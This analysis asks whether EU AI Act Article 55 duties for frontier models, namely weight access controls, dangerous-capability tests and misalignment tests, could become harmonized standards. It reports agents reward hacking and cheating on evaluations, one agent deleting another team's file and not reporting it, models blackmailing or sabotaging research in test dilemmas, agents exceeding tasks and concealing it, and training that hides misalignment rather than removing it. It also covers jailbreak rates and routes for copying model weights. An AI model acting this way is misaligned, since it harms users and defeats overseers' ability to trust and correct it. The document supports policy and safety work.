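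The Commission could reply that Article 55 expressly covers risks from a model's development, and that provision would mean little if everything before release were exempt. Bloomberg's sources similarly suggested that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The outcome may depend largely on whether some version of the models was already on the market. If so, the exclusion would be harder to invoke, because the company would already have had to manage the risks of that model.

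The code could also matter in such a case, because OpenAI and Anthropic both signed it. Its safety and security chapter covers loss of control and applies throughout a model's life, including before release. Both the companies and the Commission could use the companies' reports and test records as evidence of whether they had followed the code. The Commission could also decide that the code's measures were not enough to meet Article 55, but it would then have to explain why it had found the code adequate.

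## Whether frontier model safeguards could be written as harmonized standards

Experts could already write harmonized standards for some of the safeguards for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Rules on who can copy a model are the easiest to write in a form an assessor can check. Tests for dangerous capabilities are harder to standardize because a laboratory can measure what a model does without knowing which score is safe. Safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, are the hardest because a model can pass a test for misalignment and still misbehave elsewhere.

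### Three sample requirements

A cited standard could give a presumption of conformity with any of the duties in Article 55 of the AI Act, which apply to providers of models with systemic risk. The table gives an illustrative clause and test for each safeguard. A real committee would debate the numbers in these clauses.

| Safeguard | Sample requirement | Sample test |
|---|---|---|
| Access controls on model weights | No person or program can copy more than 1 percent of the weights out of the protected servers in any 30 days, unless two other people approve the transfer. The system logs every attempt. | A tester with an engineer's account tries 30 listed ways of copying the weights. The provider passes if all 30 fail and appear in the log. |
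| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Before release, the provider gives a version of the model without refusal training 50 hacking tasks, with listed tools and ten attempts at each. If the model completes more than ten tasks, the provider must add stricter safeguards. | A second laboratory repeats the exercise. The two results may differ by at most three tasks. |
| Measures against misalignment | The model takes a forbidden action in at most 1 percent of all runs, and in at most 5 percent of the runs in any one scenario. | An outside laboratory runs the model 40 times in each of 25 scenarios that the provider has not seen. |

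Under the European Commission's checklist, standards should have clear wording and reproducible tests with verifiable results. Their requirements should also concern the product, not the firm. Article 55 fits this last criterion poorly because each of its duties is something the provider must do. But the Commission has cited EN 18286, a standard on company processes, so this criterion alone would probably not rule out a standard for Article 55.

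### Access to model weights

The sample clause on weights does well against the checklist. It contains a limit, a period and a rule for exceptions, so two assessors checking the same access settings should reach the same conclusion. The 30-day period matters because an employee could otherwise build a full copy from 100 small transfers. The test is also easier to reproduce than most AI tests because an access rule, unlike a language model, normally produces the same result every time.

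The clause applies to programs as well as people because an AI agent inside the developer's network could also copy files. Nannini and colleagues argue that a standard for agents must address access rights in the system's architecture, outside the language model. A developer could instruct its model not to copy the weights, but the model might fail to follow the instruction or an attacker might override it. Access controls on the server can block the transfer in either case.

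Passing the test would show that 30 known routes were closed on one day. The weights could still be at risk from two employees working together, an undiscovered flaw, or a later change to the settings. The list of routes would also become outdated. Nannini and colleagues point out that recent surveys of attacks on AI agents appeared too late for the January 2026 drafts of the AI Act's cybersecurity standard. Thieves could also use a published list to learn which routes the tester will not try. The standard could let the tester add unlisted routes, but the results would then be harder to compare.

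The committee would also have to decide which attackers the protection should withstand. The sample clause might stop a careless or dishonest employee, but probably not a foreign intelligence service. A standard could define several levels of protection, each meant to withstand a stronger attacker than the last, and an assessor could verify each one. Someone would still have to decide which models need which level, which is partly a political question because stronger protection costs more and can slow research.

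### Tests for dangerous capabilities

The sample clause on hacking is clear about the procedure. It fixes the number of tasks, the tools and the number of attempts, and anyone can count how many tasks the model completes. It requires testing a version of the model without refusal training because refusals can hide the model's abilities.

Two laboratories will rarely get identical results, so Bisconti and Galisai suggest that laboratories report how much their results vary between runs and between hardware configurations, and that providers supply a test environment that others can easily rerun. The list of tools can also affect the result. A model that fails a task with basic tools may complete it with better ones or more time. A provider that wants a low score has no reason to go beyond the list.

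A test loses value once developers can train their models on it. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how AI models perform on safety tests by the security company Gray Swan, therefore keeps its test items private. The Court of Justice, however, found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonized standards. If a standard included the 50 hacking tasks, developers could train on them and criminals could study them. The standard could instead describe the method and the difficulty of the tasks and leave the tasks themselves with the laboratories, but providers would then have to accept results they could not fully check.

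Models sometimes break the rules of a test, which makes their scores harder to interpret. If a model completes a hacking task by finding the answer file, for example, a laboratory needs a rule for whether that counts as a success. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, used an automated monitor to look for unprompted cheating in its own evaluations. It treats its counts as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases.

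The most difficult part of the clause is the limit of ten tasks. In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) examine a similar problem in the AI Act's accuracy requirement for high-risk systems. They identify four choices: which measures to use, how to balance them, which data to test on, and what result to accept. In their example, an app for detecting melanoma, a rare skin cancer, could be right for almost everyone by always answering that there was no melanoma, but it would miss every case. Each choice depends on which errors matter most. They expect the accuracy standard to prescribe a procedure and leave these choices to providers.

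The same would probably happen with hacking. A laboratory can find that a model completes 11 of 50 hacking tasks, but it cannot measure how much extra cybercrime society should accept in return for a useful model.

### Measures against misalignment

A standard could prescribe how developers train a model or test how the finished model behaves. An assessor could easily use the developer's records to check compliance with a training rule, but the effect of the training is harder to predict. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a model specification, which describes how a model should behave, before giving them the usual alignment training. Models with identical alignment training could adopt different values depending on the specification in those documents. Two developers could therefore follow the same prescribed step and produce models that behave differently.

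The sample clause tests behavior instead. Gray Swan has a comparable test for reward hacking, in which an AI agent takes a shortcut that satisfies the scoring without doing the job properly. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times. In one case, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

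Most people would agree that the agent should not have done this. It is harder to say whether an agent that leaves an embarrassing detail out of its report has misled the user. The standard would have to define forbidden actions precisely enough for two laboratories to classify the same run the same way.

Such actions are also difficult to detect. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) notes that researchers usually rely on human inspection or AI judges, both of which can be unreliable. It instead plants shortcuts in ordinary coding tasks so that software can detect automatically when an agent takes one. This meets the demand for objective verification, but only for the shortcuts that someone thought to plant.

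The sample clause sets a separate limit for each scenario because an average can hide a serious fault in one of them. Gray Swan reports the mean across its 25 scenarios, so a model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the others would score 4 percent.

Small details of a test can also change its result. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in a story where an AI could sabotage cancer research. The model misbehaved much more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. To make such a test reproducible, a standard would have to specify the AI's name, or require laboratories to vary it and report each result.

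### What a passed test proves

Kutasov and colleagues also studied what happens when a developer trains a model on cases that resemble the test. The test used fictional dilemmas in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 percent of cases. Training it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well lowered the rate only to 15 percent. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and a larger set of such examples lowered it to about 1 percent.

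Training on cases similar to the test almost eliminated the problem there but did not reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits. The researchers call this kind of training risky because it removes little of the misalignment and makes it harder to detect. They also tried training on conversations in which the model advises a user facing an ethical dilemma. This achieved the same improvement on the test with about a twenty-eighth of the data, and the model did better on a broader assessment of misbehavior.

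A regulator who saw only the test scores could not have told the two approaches apart. Anthropic saw a similar result with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model it released. After training on dilemmas like those in the test, the model's rate of blackmail fell to nearly zero, but it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

One company ran these experiments on its own models, and the audits also have limits. The results still matter for standards because a developer could produce the same effect without meaning to deceive anyone. If a published test has legal consequences, every developer has a reason to train on similar cases.

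Secret scenarios reduce this problem and can identify bad models. On Gray Swan's private test, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent, while Faisal reports 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Frequent cheating is a warning sign for more serious work, as the title of Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026) suggests. A low rate is less informative, because Gray Swan's scenarios are ordinary tasks and a model may behave differently when more is at stake.

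Even rare failures add up when many people use a model. If a model took no forbidden action in the 1,000 runs of the sample test, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. At that rate, a million similar tasks a day would lead to about 3,000 forbidden actions daily.

Jailbreaks are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. In a Gray Swan competition in November 2026, participants succeeded in 0.3 percent of attempts against the most resistant of 24 models. If each attempt had the same independent chance, someone who made 1,000 of them would have a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A standard that limited the success rate per attempt would therefore do little unless the provider also detected and blocked people who kept trying.

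Incidents in actual use can reveal faults that tests miss. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalog by the AI evaluation organization METR, lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against the user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and tried to conceal something. The catalog does not count the tasks that went well, so it cannot show how common such behavior is, but it can help testers write better scenarios.

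A fixed test therefore works better as a minimum requirement than as proof of safety, because a model that passes still needs other checks. If a model fails, the provider must deal with the fault.

### The case for model standards

The main attraction of harmonized standards is that technical detail can change while the law stays the same. Article 55 mentions neither hacking tasks nor access logs, so the Commission could cite a standard with a better test without asking the European Parliament and the Council to amend the Act. But this works only if someone keeps the standards current, and updates have been slow in other sectors. The code of practice also keeps technical detail out of the law, and the AI Office can have it reviewed without going through the standards bodies.

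Another advantage is that a provider may use a better method than the one in the standard. This freedom is more valuable for frontier models than for toys, because researchers are still inventing the methods. For example, if the law itself required training on dilemmas that resemble the test, Anthropic would have to keep doing this even after finding a better method.

Critics argue that harmonized standards tend to become compulsory in practice. The pressure to follow them is probably weaker for frontier developers than for a company with 80 employees that sells hiring software, since frontier developers are usually larger and no model provider needs a notified body. A small developer whose model counts as a systemic risk might still have little choice.

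Standards would also give developers more legal certainty, and competitors would face the same test. Under the code, each signatory defines its own risk tiers, so a cautious company may lose business to one that accepts more risk.

The certainty a harmonized standard gives developers depends on a precise Annex ZA, which maps the standard to the law. Bisconti and Galisai warn that a vague mapping weakens the presumption of conformity and makes litigation more likely. Certainty can also do harm if the standard's test is poor, because many developers will rely on the same mistake.

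### The case against

Almost 41 months passed between the first request for AI standards in May 2023 and the first citation in October 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and Claude Fable 5.2 five months later. At that pace, a developer could release eight models in 41 months, and four in the 21 months that the first Cyber Resilience Act standard took.

The risks change as the models change. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes evaluations of agents that expand their own memory and tools, copy themselves, or take part in online communities such as Moltbook. Moltbook appeared only in 2026, so a standards committee that began work in 2023 could not have planned a test for it.

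Speed matters less for clauses that do not depend on what a model can do. A rule that two people must approve any large transfer of weights would have suited both Fable 5 and Fable 5.2, but a set of hacking tasks written for the first might have been too easy for the second.

*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the robustness of high-risk systems, proposes a way to handle methods that quickly become outdated. General standards would define principles and terms, more specific ones would cover each field, and providers could add new test methods to a shared repository. The legal difficulty is that the Commission checks and cites a particular edition of a standard. If the presumption of conformity changed every time someone updated the repository, private organizations could alter the effect of EU law without that check. The repository could avoid this by offering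 methods that providers may use as evidence but that give no presumption.

The shortage of experts may be harder to overcome. Relatively few people know how to test a frontier model, and many of them work for the companies the standard would cover. JTC 21 already lacked experienced drafters for less specialized subjects. Excluding developers would make the shortage worse, but relying on them would let them help write the standard used to assess their own models.

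Outsiders can help write standards. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) notes that the consumer organization ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. However, EN 18286 covers quality management, and writing rules for that does not require access to an unreleased model. Organizations such as METR and Gray Swan could contribute more to model standards because they have studied how frontier models behave, but they may also have ties to developers. Gray Swan's website changelog, for example, mentions a credit to Meta on the reward hacking test.

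Critics also object that technical committees should not make value judgments for the public. With a limit of 5 percent on Gray Swan's reward hacking test, GPT-6.2 Astra would pass and Gemini 4 Neon would fail, while both would pass with a limit of 10 percent. The measurements cannot show which limit is right, and JTC 21 has no democratic mandate to decide how much risk people should bear.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues observe that European standards typically avoid hard questions of this kind. But if the committee leaves out the limit, each company has to set its own, as it does under the code. It would be better if legislators or the Commission set the limit and the committee defined how to measure it.

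Finally, the presumption could protect an unsafe model. Suppose a provider passes the cited test for misalignment, releases its model, and then hears from users that the model deletes their files. The AI Office would have to show why the provider had not met Article 55 despite the test result. Kutasov and colleagues' results make this a realistic concern.

The Commission could still rebut the presumption, test the model itself and require the provider to reduce the risk. But collecting the evidence takes time, and a fault that appears in one run out of 300 is harder to demonstrate than a loose eye on a stuffed toy. The Commission could limit the danger by citing the test only for the duty to evaluate the model, so that a good score would not create a presumption that the provider had reduced the risks enough.

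### Which designs could work

A process standard for frontier models could follow the precedent of EN 18286 and build on the code of practice. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) shows how this might begin. It interprets the code's commitment on who manages systemic risk within a company, notes how the commitment reflects good practice in other safety-critical industries, and turns it into a detailed checklist. The commitment distinguishes four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. An assessor could verify from documents whether a company had assigned each one and provided the necessary staff, money and computing power.

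Compliance with a process standard would not prove that a model is safe, because a company could assign all four responsibilities and still approve a dangerous release. EN 18286 has the same gap, but the AI Act's product requirements for high-risk systems help fill it. Article 55 has few such requirements, so a process standard could cover most of the article and give a provider an almost complete presumption of conformity without proof that its model is safe.

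Drafters could reduce this risk by requiring an assurance case. Bisconti and Galisai use this term for a structured argument that connects each claim about a system to evidence and states the remaining risk. Where nobody knows the right threshold, they suggest releasing the system in stages and monitoring it for early signs of harm. But an assurance case is harder to verify objectively than an access log, because two competent assessors may disagree about whether its argument is convincing.

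The evidence better supports harmonized standards that cover only some of the safeguards. CEN and CENELEC could standardize access controls and the procedure for capability tests, but leave out misalignment and the acceptable level of risk. Providers would then have to show the AI Office in another way that they comply on those two points.

A harmonized standard that covers only some duties would create a legal problem, because Article 55(2) lets providers rely on the code of practice until a harmonized standard is published. Read literally, the article could end the right to rely on the code for every duty once a standard on access to model weights is published. Legislators more likely meant the right to end only for the duties the standard covers, but they should clarify this before anyone publishes a partial standard.

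The Commission could also write common specifications for model providers. It would be better suited than JTC 21 to set limits on acceptable risk, since it answers to the European Parliament and has to consult a committee of member states. But it would first have to request a standard for models and fail to get a suitable one. The stricter rule for departing from a common specification could discourage better methods, unless the Commission specified only the limits and let providers choose their methods.

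The last option is to start with the code and turn parts of it into a standard once they have worked in practice. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends a similar approach, in which regulators begin with broad principles, closely supervise how developers apply them, and build up expertise. The rules would probably become more specific over time. Under the AI Act, the AI Office could use signatories' reports to learn which test methods give consistent results, and the Commission could request standards only for those. This would avoid a problem with the 2023 request, which covered subjects that lacked mature test methods.

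Turning the code into a standard would take time, and drafting by consensus could weaken commitments that independent experts wrote. Companies that refused to sign the code could try to renegotiate its content in JTC 21. Access controls on model weights would be a sensible first subject, because assessors can already verify them and they go out of date more slowly than tests of a model's abilities. A standard that gives a presumption of conformity on misalignment should wait until researchers have tests whose results hold outside the test scenarios.
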